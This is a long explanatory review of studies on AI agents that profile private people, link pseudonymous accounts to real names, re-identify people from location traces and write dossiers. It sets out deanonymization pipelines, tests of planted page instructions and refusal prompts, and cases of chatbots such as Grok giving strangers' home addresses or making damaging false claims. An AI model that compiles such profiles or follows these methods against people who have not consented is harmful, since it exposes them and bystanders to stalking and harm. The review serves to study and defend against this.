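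Chen and colleagues looked for defenses that three groups could use: the companies that provide models, the people being profiled, and the organizations that publish information about them.

They wrote a standing instruction that providers could use to tell a model not to help identify or profile private individuals, and tested it with four models at four stages of the agent's work. It blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was GPT-4o's reasoning stage, where it blocked 6.9% of attempts. The test favored the defense by also counting garbled output as a success.

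A company that controls the whole product may be able to stop profiling that an instruction to the model does not. In the main test, Google's own deep research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 requests, while the same model inside IcebergExplorer refused only one. Chen and colleagues also suggest filters that detect repeated searches about one person, but they didn't test any.

Adding text to a person's own web pages rarely misled the agent. The researchers tried planting an instruction to ignore the page's contents, planting false facts, and doing both, and none of these worked more than 0.23% of the time with any of the four models. Deleting a page helps more, but archives and mirror sites may keep copies. Some volunteers reduced their exposure by using the agent's report to ask publishers to take down particular pages, and got both the originals and the copies removed.

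Universities and other institutions had published much of the information, so the subjects couldn't control it. Seven of 49 images the agent collected carried hidden data such as the camera model or, in some cases, the location. Chen and colleagues propose that publishers remove hidden data from photos and documents, stop linking people's profiles across sites without permission, and use initials in award announcements when full names aren't needed. The team didn't measure how much these changes would reduce what an agent finds. The changes wouldn't affect copies already online, and an award announcement with only initials is less useful to the winner.

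### Common names and thin records

Most people in these studies were easy to look up. Computer scientists have publication lists and university pages, and Chen and colleagues chose them as close to a worst case. A newer study, *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026), has a similar limitation because its 14 participants, all cybersecurity professionals, came from the researchers' own network and had active Facebook and LinkedIn accounts. They checked profiles that a system had compiled from their public accounts at a cost of $0.14 to $0.18 per profile. The extracted facts had an F1 of 97.3%, and participants rated the system's inferences 4.73 out of 5 on average.

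People can judge profiles of themselves better than anyone else can, but even they can't list everything about them that is online, so the studies that start from a name measure precision much better than recall. More data doesn't guarantee a better profile. Casoria and Romano's system scored lowest, at 84.1%, on the person with the most material, mainly because it missed many items.

People with common names face a different risk, which is that an agent will attribute a stranger's history to them. A high average accuracy can obscure these errors. Suppose an agent profiles 30 people, gets 28 of them entirely right and fills the other two profiles with facts about namesakes. If the profiles are equally long, its average accuracy is 93%, about the same as IcebergExplorer's with Gemini. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a name like "John Smith" takes extensive effort to disambiguate. An affiliation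 helps only if it appears on the pages, and a local news story about a John Smith may not include his workplace.

People who leave few traces online are harder to profile. In the phishing study, up to 40.7% of participants outside academia said that nothing in an email matched them, compared with at most 12.1% of the academic researchers. Du and colleagues say that AutoProfiler works less well on people who seldom post. But a short history can reveal a lot if the posts are personal. Du and colleagues' invented users averaged only 26 comments, and AutoProfiler with GPT-4 still got 81% of their ages right.

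When a model finds little evidence about someone, it may guess from stereotypes. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) describes a test in which models received only usernames from X, formerly Twitter. They predicted demographic details with reasonable accuracy for 48 artificial accounts and 1,384 survey participants. The artificial accounts also showed that models may introduce gender and political biases against accounts with little activity when they interpret profiles. Someone who rarely posts may therefore be more likely to be given a partly invented profile, although they may also be less likely to have a secret exposed.

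## Finding the person behind a pseudonym

A profile can describe someone without naming them. Suppose a pseudonymous forum user mentions over several years that they inspect bridges, moved from Porto to Bristol, play the bassoon and once spoke at a small conference on river crossings. Many people fit each clue, but perhaps only one fits them all. The user has unintentionally written something like a BrowseComp question, and an agent can work on it the same way, by testing candidates against one clue after another. *Deanonymization* means linking a pseudonymous account or an anonymized record to a real person.

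The question of who is behind a pseudonym may have no answer on the web, though, unlike a BrowseComp question. The bridge inspector may never have appeared on a public page, and the conference may not have published its list of speakers. An agent can't know beforehand which accounts it can trace, so it has to recognize when to give up. BrowseComp's scoring doesn't reward giving up, but in a real search it keeps the agent from misidentifying bystanders.

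### Known answers without unmasking anyone

To score an agent on this task, a tester must know who owns each account, but pseudonymous users haven't revealed their identities. Lermen and colleagues solved this problem in two ways.

The researchers first collected accounts that weren't anonymous, such as those of Hacker News users who linked to their LinkedIn pages, and had a language model anonymize them. The model removed any detail that would lead straight to the user in a web search, such as a personal website or username. It replaced the name of a project the user had founded with a general description. It kept details that wouldn't individually identify the user, such as a university, an age range, a hobby or a colleague's name.

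In their other method, the researchers split one person's posts into two artificial accounts and tested whether a program could match them. They knew both halves came from the same account, so they never needed the person's name.

### The agent on the open web

Besides the 338 Hacker News users, the team tested its web-searching agent on two small groups from Reddit and a set of interviews with scientists:

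| Group | Targets | Right | Wrong | No answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% | 52% |
| Software engineers seeking career advice on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% | 25% |
| Interviewed scientists (checked by hand) | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% | 27% |

These experiments cost less than $2,000 in total.

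The engineers were harder to find, probably because many of their comments were about generic topics and mentioned no employer or project. The agent mostly gave no answer for them. It guessed more often for the academics and gave a wrong name for 20% of them, compared with 7% of the Hacker News users. The Reddit groups are too small for precise rates, but they suggest that an agent's caution can vary with the kind of account.

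### The interviews that Anthropic published

The scientists in the last row had not linked their names to what they said. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its Claude model asked professionals how they use AI at work. The 125 scientists among them described recent research projects, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication.

Li (2026), a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tested this protection in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. A model picked out 24 interviews that seemed to discuss published work, and an agent then looked for the publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The agent reported "very high" confidence in seven matches. Li checked them by hand and accepted six. She rejected the seventh because the project still appeared to be under review, although the agent had found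 earlier papers by mostly the same team.

A matching paper doesn't always identify the interviewee, since most papers have several authors. But some of the six matches were theses, which have only one.

Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the interviews. It named 11 scientists, and the team rejected two names because the interviews contradicted them. The remaining nine matches represent 27% of the interviews attempted and 7% of the 125 scientists. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%). Neither team had a list of participants to check against, so all these counts depend on the researchers' judgment. The number of identifiable people could be higher, because the searches may have missed some.

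Being identified could hurt the participants. Li found that some had criticized colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, and that others had described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules.

Li reported her results to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. A spokesperson repeated the point about consent in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026).

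Participants who consented to publication may still have expected not to be identified. In the script for the general workforce, the interviewer promised that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, though the scientists may not have received the same promise. Li, quoted by Northeastern University, also thinks people reveal details gradually as they answer an AI's questions and may not notice how much they have shared.

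### Matching accounts in four stages

The open-web agent gives only one pair of precision and recall values, so researchers can't see how many people it would find at higher precision. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second method that searches a fixed pool of accounts. It starts with a named person's LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's pseudonymous account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, as a stalker or an employer might.

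1. *Extract.* A language model summarizes the identifying facts in each account's posts.
2. *Search.* The program converts the summaries into embeddings, the lists of numbers that BrowseComp-Plus also uses to compare meanings, and selects the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. *Reason.* One model chooses the best candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. *Calibrate.* The stronger model states its confidence. The researchers set a minimum, and the program abstains below it.

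Raising the minimum removes wrong matches but also some right ones. The team searched for 987 people, all of whom had an account in the pool, and measured recall at different levels of precision:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
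| All four stages, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The first row adapts the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on film ratings. It reduces each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as cities and programming languages. This discards most of what people write, which partly explains the very low score. The comparison with the second row is more informative because it shows how much the later stages add. Similar summaries are weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, but a model that compares the details can often tell whether they do.

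At 99% precision, the full method finds about 445 people and makes only four or five mistakes, so a couple more or fewer errors could change the recall considerably. In a separate analysis, the same paper reports 33.0% recall for the same pool and precision.

The method matched a much smaller share of users when their accounts contained less information. In one test, the team split 9,781 Reddit users' posts about films between two sets of forums and kept only the films, ratings and dates. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both sets to 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten. In another test, the team split longer and more varied Reddit histories into earlier and later halves, with a year's gap between them. The method matched about a third of those users at 99% precision.

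Larger pools contain more lookalikes. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The team fitted a straight line to such results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The line predicts a recall of about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The 27% figure depends on the trend continuing to a pool more than a thousand times larger than any the team tested.

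### Wrong names when few accounts are traceable

Every Hacker News user in the open-web test had a findable name, but many pseudonymous accounts don't. Including those accounts can greatly reduce an agent's precision, even if the agent searches just as well.

If an agent searched for the owners of 1,000 accounts and could find only 100 of them, the 67% recall measured on Hacker News would mean 67 correct names. The agent also gave wrong names for 25 of the 338 Hacker News users, or 7.4%. If that rate held across all 1,000 accounts, it would give 74 wrong names, and more than half of its answers would be wrong.

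| Findable owners per 1,000 accounts | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 670 | 74 | 90% |
| 500 | 335 | 74 | 82% |
| 100 | 67 | 74 | 48% |
| 10 | 7 | 74 | 8% |

Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = pR ÷ (pR + pM + (1 − p)F)

Here *p* is the share of accounts with a findable match and *R* is recall. *M* is the rate of wrong names among accounts that have a match, and *F* is the rate among those that don't. The table assumes that *M* and *F* are both 7.4%, but the open-web test couldn't measure *F*. *F* might be lower, because an agent that finds no good candidate may abstain. If *F* were 1% and *M* stayed at 7.4%, precision with 100 findable owners would be about 80%.

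The team did measure *F* for its fixed-pool method, using 5,000 Reddit histories that had no match in the pool. From this, it estimates that the method could still find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

That estimate is less certain than it sounds. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them. To keep its precision at 90%, it could make only one false match among the other 999,900. A single false match among the 5,000 test histories would imply about 200 per million, so the estimate must come from a confidence level at which the test produced none. But zero false matches in 5,000 is also statistically compatible with a true rate of 600 per million, at which the method would return about 600 wrong names along with the nine right ones.

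An agent with low precision can still help a patient searcher, who could check 141 names by hand far more easily than investigate 1,000 accounts. Low precision is most dangerous to bystanders when someone acts on the names without checking them.

### Whether the test accounts were too easy

People who link their real names to an account probably reveal more in their posts than people who want to stay hidden. Removing the link later doesn't make their posts more guarded. A reader of Lermen and colleagues' online summary raised this objection. Another replied that the Anthropic interviews came closest to a proper test because the company had redacted them.

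Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the recall they report may be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for other accounts, because a well-calibrated program should not guess wrongly more often on harder profiles. They therefore emphasize results with few false matches.

This reply is only partly convincing. Their own open-web agent gave wrong names for 3% of one group and 20% of another, although the groups were small. Even if the rate of wrong guesses stays the same, precision falls when the agent finds fewer people. With 20% recall and 7.4% wrong guesses, precision would be 73% instead of 90%. The interviews are better evidence that the threat extends beyond people who link their accounts, but scientists who describe published projects are unusually easy to trace.

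Wen and Li built a larger test with known answers. It covered 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human judges could not distinguish a sample of the invented interviews from real ones. The five best setups, two of which used open-weight models, each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people.

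These people had also chosen to be public, so the test doesn't answer the objection. It does show that the agents failed mostly at search. When a search result contained the right name, they identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best setup retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews. People whose pages didn't come up in a search were therefore still mostly protected.

The agents' stated confidence also helped separate correct suggestions from wrong ones. Many suggestions were wrong because the agents could name several candidates per interview. For the six strongest setups with web search, keeping only the high-confidence suggestions raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. This filter didn't work for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right only 44% of the time when it reported "high" confidence, so a user would have to test each model before trusting its ratings.

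Wen and Li also tried disguising 143 interviews in which at least one setup had identified the person. Masking names of people, places and organizations lowered average accuracy only from 75.1% to 62.0%, while replacing identifying details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%. Some models flagged the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the right candidate. Planting a few false details in posts may therefore give someone some protection, but not if the true details still point to them.

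### Names that a model already knows

In Wen and Li's test, three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Across the tests, when the model stated at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time.

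It also gave the username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in a year. Someone could use this ability to link a comment from a throwaway account to the same person's main account, although a username is not a real name.

The risk falls mainly on people who have published a lot. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the author of none of the 91 stories by writers it had labeled as unfamiliar. Prolific writers may be too late to protect themselves by deleting old posts, because a model already trained on those posts retains what it learned.

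### Weaker clues and harmless requests

A search history or a list of film ratings contains no self-description. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose agents could link such records without a program designed for the task.

Researchers repeated the Netflix experiment with pools of 1,000 subscribers. The agent received a few of one person's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and had to find that person's record. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the original method both succeeded about 99% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, while the original method succeeded 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when it allowed for larger errors in the dates. Claude 4.5 did worse than the original method, at 53.3%.

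The team also used search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. They removed histories in which people had searched for themselves, then chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access identified ten people whose names the researchers could support with public evidence. Because the team chose histories with many clues, the result doesn't give a general success rate. But each match linked a person's name to everything else they had searched for, which can include illnesses, debts and family crises.

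Agents sometimes linked records without being asked to identify anyone. Ko and colleagues created pairs of ten-record tables about invented people, with one person appearing in both tables. They asked the agents ordinary questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of these tasks, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. The tasks required information from both tables, so the agents had some legitimate reason to match records. When the researchers asked directly for the shared person, GPT-5's rate rose to 85%.

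Everyday chatbot conversations were less revealing. The team masked names and other direct identifiers in 30 ChatGPT conversations that contained personal information, and an agent identified one person. The conversations came from the researchers' own group of at most 12 users, so the team could confirm the name was correct.

### Names from location traces

Data brokers sell records of where phones have been, usually without names. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested whether an agent could work out whose phone produced such a record.

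Researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. They then searched the web by hand and judged that 25 could be individually identified. They could narrow two others to a household but couldn't identify the remaining 16.

The agent inferred a home and a workplace from each trace, looked for people connected to both and sought independent confirmation. It stopped if the evidence was too weak, for example when the home was in a large apartment block. It named 19 people, 18 of them correctly (95% precision). Those 18 were 72% of the 25 identifiable volunteers and 42% of all 43. Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes. A 2007 study that used simpler software and an online phone directory named about 5% of its 172 drivers.

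Unlike the Hacker News test, this one included 16 volunteers the agent should not have been able to identify. It named no one for 14 of them. For the other two, it named the wrong person in one case and chose the wrong household in the other. It also missed seven volunteers who could be identified. For two of those seven, it had found the right name but withheld it because it judged the evidence insufficient.

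Even this careful agent would be much less reliable on a list of mostly untraceable people. It gave a wrong name for one of the 18 volunteers who couldn't be individually identified. If only 100 of 1,000 phone owners were identifiable, the same rates would produce 72 right names and 50 wrong ones. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single mistake.

Nearly half of the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, and 19 appeared in a public residential register, which made them easier to find. The success rate would probably be lower in a city of apartment blocks or a country without such registers. Real broker data would also include visits to clubs and restaurants, which could help an agent confirm a name. However, its location data would be less accurate, which could lead the agent to the wrong house.

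## AI agents compared with private investigators

IcebergExplorer competed against PhD students, not professional investigators. A professional might have found far more than the students' 15 facts per person.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) compared an AI agent with three private investigators by giving them the same questions about seven volunteers. The investigators answered 55% correctly at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16 and scored 78% for $70. In a second experiment, the agent wrote long dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and 89 of them read and rated what it had found.

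Three of the four researchers had also worked on the February study by Lermen and colleagues, in which an agent tried to name the people behind pseudonymous accounts. The new agent starts with the name and looks for facts about the person's family, relationships and whereabouts. The researchers focus mainly on price, arguing that cost has always protected privacy online because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". This is practical obscurity defined as a monetary cost, so an experiment can measure how much of it remains.

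### What the agent could search

In *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report for the Russian security news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) writes that the agent needs a name and enough other information to distinguish the person from others with the same name. It then investigates and writes a dossier with almost no help from an operator.

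The researchers limited the agent to sources that anyone can query online. These included social networks, public registers, websites and photos, but also commercial databases, some of which search data from past leaks. The agent had no access to closed government or company systems.

The information anyone can query therefore includes more than what someone chose to publish. If a shop's customer records leak, they may connect a person's name to an old address or a forgotten username. The customer never published that connection and can't take it down. Advice to post less or delete old accounts doesn't help with leaked records.

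Some of the agent's methods went beyond web search. It guessed the addresses of separate sections of a website, and it inferred time zones from Git, a program that records when a programmer makes each change to code. If someone's changes carry another continent's time zone for two weeks, that person was probably traveling. The agent reconstructed some volunteers' travel histories this way, although programmers who share code are unlikely to expect it to reveal where they have been.

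Data brokers and face-search companies already sold information about ordinary people, as the paper acknowledges. But they depended on specialized data and tools, and it took a skilled person's time to connect their results with other information, which the AI agent now does itself.

The researchers have not released the agent because others could misuse it, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Keeping the agent private makes it harder to copy, but also prevents other researchers from running it on different people or testing how much of its success comes from the language model and how much from the paid databases.

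### Eighty-eight questions about seven people

The 88 questions, 12 or 13 per volunteer, were about the volunteers' relatives, romantic relationships, homes and other parts of their lives. The list was fixed before the investigations began. The score was the share of questions answered correctly.

A fixed list of questions makes this a stricter test than counting the facts in a profile. An agent that writes its own profile can fill it with whatever is easy to find, as IcebergExplorer did with professional accomplishments. Those earn no credit here if the question is where the volunteer's former partner lives. However, the score does not separate wrong answers from blanks, so 55% could mean that the investigator left the other answers blank when unsure, or guessed and got them wrong.

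The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services, so the experiment compared the agent with professionals who could also use AI. They spent about four hours on each investigation and charged an average of $72 an hour, which accounts for essentially all of the $284.

Dividing the costs by the number of right answers gives a clearer picture of what the money bought:

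| | Investigators | Agent, smaller budget | Agent, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per volunteer | $284 | $16 | $70 |
| Questions answered correctly | 55% | 55% | 78% |
| Right answers per volunteer | 6.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Cost per right answer | $41 | $2.30 | $7.10 |

Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 added about three correct answers per volunteer, at roughly $19 each. Each added answer cost about eight times as much as an earlier one, but less than half as much as an investigator's answer.

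According to Antipov, the agent correctly answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators did. Its 78% score amounts to about 69 of the 88 questions. If the 15 were among those 69, then each of the other 54 was also answered correctly by at least one investigator. The investigators as a group therefore answered more questions than their 55% average suggests, but a client would have paid three times as much to hire all three as to hire one.

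The paper's headline figure, an 18-fold difference in cost, applies only at a score of 55%. The investigators never reached 78%, so their cost at that score is unknown. If their costs had risen in the same proportion as the agent's, they would have cost about $1,240 per volunteer. That estimate is uncertain because the investigators might have found some of the missing answers with a single phone call and been unable to find others at any price.

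Under the rules, the investigators could not make phone calls, interview witnesses, visit places or use records that exist only offline. These include some of their ordinary methods, so the comparison is unfair as a judgment of the profession. The restrictions matter less for measuring the risk to the person under investigation, because the excluded methods are also the most likely to alert them. A former neighbor who gets a call from a stranger may warn the person, but the person would usually not notice a search of web pages and databases.

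The scores are also imprecise. If the 88 questions were independent, chance could move a score of 55% by about ten points in either direction. The real margin is probably wider because some answers share a source. One wedding announcement might supply a spouse's name, a date and two sets of parents, and an investigator who missed the page would miss all of them. The agent's 23-point advantage at the larger budget is good evidence that it can compete with professionals online, but the trial had only seven volunteers and three investigators, so the size of the advantage could easily change in a larger trial.

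The cost comparison also depends on whether anyone checks the agent's work. If a client pays an investigator for one hour to verify the answers, the total rises from $16 to $88, and hiring an investigator for the whole job costs about three times as much instead of 18 times. People who care little about mistakes, such as someone who wants to harass others, may skip this check and so save the most.

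### Dossiers on about 140 volunteers

In the second experiment, the agent decided for itself what to report. The volunteers had given informed consent, and the study had passed an ethics review. The average dossier was 12,800 words long, about 25 single-spaced pages, and included 12 photos. It cost about $100.

The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full and completed the survey gave these answers:

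| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the dossier | 8.2 out of 10 on average |
| Human work needed to produce something comparable | 30 hours (median) |
| Doubted that a human could produce it at all | 12% |
| Surprising findings per dossier | 11 (median) |
| Saw a high potential for harm | 27% |
| Found at least one error | 97% |

At the investigators' average rate, 30 hours of work would cost $2,160, nearly 22 times the price of the dossier. This figure is less reliable than the $284 from the first experiment, because the volunteers were estimating the time needed for a job that most of them had presumably never done. Even if their estimates were far too high, the agent would still be cheaper. At $72 an hour, $100 buys about 83 minutes of an investigator's time, and just typing 12,800 words at 40 words a minute takes more than five hours. However, a human investigator might write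 a much shorter report that served the client just as well.

The accuracy rating is the volunteers' overall judgment, so 8.2 out of 10 doesn't mean that 82% of the statements were true. A volunteer might lower the rating for one insulting mistake, or raise it because the agent found something astonishing.

The 27% who saw a risk of serious harm amount to about 24 people. 爱范儿 describes this as a risk to the volunteers themselves or people close to them. About 51 of the 140 volunteers did not complete the survey, so the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the 51 saw such a risk, to 54%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but some volunteers may have stopped reading because the first pages upset them.

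The choice of volunteers may have affected the result in the same direction. A person hiding from a violent former partner, or keeping a secret that could end a marriage, has good reason not to let researchers investigate them, so the people with the most to lose were probably underrepresented. But people who sign up for a study of online profiling may also be more active online than average, and therefore easier to profile.

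### What surprised the volunteers

About 80% of the volunteers reported at least one notable discovery. Antipov describes these as facts the volunteers considered extremely hard to find, while 爱范儿 describes them as findings that shocked the volunteers. The difference matters because an old sports result, for example, can be very hard to find without shocking anyone. The individual cases in the paper are more informative than the percentage.

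In one case, the agent compared the dates of two relationships, which would have been unremarkable separately. It found evidence that a volunteer's relationship with a current partner might go back to 2017, and that a relationship with a former partner had lasted from 2017 to 2019. The volunteer confirmed the overlap and wrote that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden".

Another volunteer was sure that no website listed their home address. The agent worked it out from an email address whose domain name combined an abbreviation of the street name with the house number. A person skimming the page might never have noticed that the domain name contained a home address.

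The agent identified a third volunteer as the child of a colonel, although the volunteer said neither parent nor child had ever written publicly about being related. It found that another volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. In other cases, it found that a volunteer had a relative in a psychiatric institution and linked volunteers to social media accounts they had long used anonymously.

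Relatives and acquaintances had posted some of the information behind the unexpected findings. People can control their own posts, but they have little control over what others post about them, such as a family tree that a cousin uploads or a holiday photo that a friend tags them in.

The former partner, the missing father and the relative in the institution had not volunteered, but they all appear in a volunteer's dossier. The volunteers could consent only for themselves, so even a carefully run study of this ability exposes bystanders to some extent. An investigation without consent exposes them much more, because an agent has to investigate a person's relatives to describe the family.

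### Errors in the dossiers

Of the volunteers who completed the survey, 97% reported at least one mistake. A closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted.

Both figures can be right because the dossiers are so long. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a dossier with *n* statements contains at least one false one is:

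1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 115 statements, the chance of at least one error is 97%, and a 12,800-word dossier probably contains more statements than that. Even an agent that gets nearly every statement right can therefore make a mistake about almost every person it investigates.

Some of the mistakes were comical, such as when the agent took a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat to be the profile of a volunteer's sister. A more serious mistake was wrongly accusing one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could destroy a career. Search agents can easily make this mistake because many real achievements leave no trace online. An agent that finds no record of a prize may treat that as evidence that the prize never existed.

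According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements assessed for harm could have done significant damage. If that share applies to the 3% of statements that were false, about one statement in 250 is both false and potentially damaging. A dossier with 300 statements would then contain about nine false ones, of which slightly more than one, on average, could do significant damage.

The volunteers could recognize these errors because they knew their own lives, but an employer, landlord or jealous former partner who ordered the dossier could not. Such a reader might check a few statements, find them correct and reasonably conclude that the rest were too. The accuracy of the other 97% makes the false 3% more believable, especially when the false claims appear alongside photos, dates and names that the reader recognizes.

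A higher score on the 88 questions would not necessarily solve this problem. Those questions measured how much the agent could find, while the check of the 20 dossiers measured how much of what it wrote was true. The agent found more answers with the larger budget in the first experiment, but a larger budget may also let an agent add more doubtful claims to a dossier.

A false rate of 3% is low compared with earlier systems such as IcebergExplorer, whose best rate was about 7%. The two studies used different volunteers and ways of checking, so the difference between the rates isn't an exact measure of how much agents have improved. A lower rate can also produce just as many mistakes if the dossier is several times as long.

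### A trial with planted decoys

The researchers also tried to mislead the agent about one volunteer. They chose false details that they could control and later reverse, and that other people were unlikely to notice. They added an invented girlfriend to a paper's acknowledgments, changed the birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

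The decoys did not fool the agent. It compared the details with other sources and wrote in the dossier that the person was deliberately engaging in mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking, or about $5 for a $100 dossier. At that rate, a person would need 20 decoys to double the price.

False details had more effect in Wen and Li's disguised interviews, where the agent had only the interview text to start from. In the decoy trial, the agent already had the volunteer's name and could find true versions of the same facts elsewhere. A wrong birth year on one profile is easy to spot if a graduation notice and a sports result both point to a different year.

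The trial involved only one volunteer and a few mild lies, so a larger or more consistent set of decoys might still work. But it suggests that decoys carry their own risks. The agent noticed that the person was trying to hide something, which could interest a hostile reader more than the true home town would have. Altered internship dates could also make a résumé look dishonest, and the agent had already accused one volunteer of exaggeration even without altered dates.

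### What the volunteers thought an AI should do

At the end of the survey, 42% of the participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile a person, and 14% thought they should usually help. The remaining 44% took neither position. If all 89 participants answered, about 37 favored refusal, 12 favored help and 40 favored neither.

These people may have been more cautious than the general public because they had just read about 25 pages on their own private lives, or less cautious because they had been comfortable enough to let an AI investigate them. The result is therefore a poor estimate of public opinion. It is more useful as evidence that people who knew what such a dossier contains were divided. Three times as many supported refusing as supported helping, but they were still not a majority.

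The large group in the middle may have had particular cases in mind. Many people would want an assistant to help someone find out what the web reveals about them, as the volunteers had just done, but to refuse a stranger who asks for the same information. The researchers want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and to test for it before releasing a model.

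### The price of investigating a whole town

The agent's known costs make it possible to estimate the cost of investigating everyone in a town of 50,000 people. The last column assumes that an investigator works 2,000 hours a year.

| Method | Cost per person | Cost for the town | Investigators' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, set questions, 55% correct | $16 | $800,000 | |
| Agent, set questions, 78% correct | $70 | $3.5 million | |
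| Agent, full dossier | $100 | $5 million | |
| Investigators, set questions, 55% correct | $284 | $14.2 million | 100 years |
| Investigators, full dossier (volunteers' estimate) | $2,160 | $108 million | 750 years |

For $16, the buyer gets about seven right answers to a dozen questions about each resident, whereas $100 buys a dossier of whatever the agent could find.

Such a project was impractical because of the number of people it required as well as its cost. To finish within a year, a buyer would need 100 investigators for the set questions or 750 for the dossiers. Many of them might refuse, and any of them could tell a journalist. A buyer who uses agents needs computing power, access to search services and a few people to run the system, which means that far fewer people could object.

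Almost no individual could afford the $5 million bill, but a government or a large company could. An individual could afford to investigate a smaller group, such as the staff of a clinic they wanted to intimidate. For a clinic with 40 employees, the agent would cost $640 for the set questions and $4,000 for full dossiers, while investigators would charge about $11,400 for the set questions alone. If the agent cost a tenth as much to run, dossiers would cost $500,000 for the whole town and $400 for the clinic's staff.

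The dossiers for the town would total 640 million words, which would take one person about 43,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute, or more than 21 working years. The buyer would probably have another model search them for whatever mattered, such as debts, affairs or political opinions. If each dossier had 300 statements and the error rates from the study held, the collection would contain nearly 60,000 false and potentially damaging statements. Unlike the volunteers, the residents would never see their dossiers, so they could not correct the errors.

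The estimate assumes that the average resident is as easy to investigate as the average volunteer. A real town includes small children, people who have never had a social media account and many people who share a name with a neighbor. The agent might stop early on some of them and cost less than $100, or it might spend the full amount and fill the dossier with facts about the wrong person.

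## People exposed by chatbots and agents on the market

Unlike the volunteers who read 25-page dossiers on themselves, the people exposed by commercial chatbots and agents had not agreed to be investigated, and some had never used the product involved. Which safeguards could have protected them depends largely on where the system got its information.

| Source of the information | Who can cut it off |
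|---|---|
| What the model remembers from training | The developer, by retraining the model or blocking the answer |
| Pages found by searching the web | The website's owner or the search service |
| A social network's own posts and profiles | The company that runs the network, and partly the person who posted |
| The user's own email, messages and files | The user, but not the people who wrote to them |

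Readers often can't tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or the web unless the product shows its sources.

### Home addresses from Grok

In December 2025, reporters at the technology site Futurism tested Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that they gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked where they lived. Grok rarely objected. It gave the correct current home address for at least ten of them and the correct current work address for four others. A stranger could therefore have used its answers to find at least 14 of the 33 people, or 42%.

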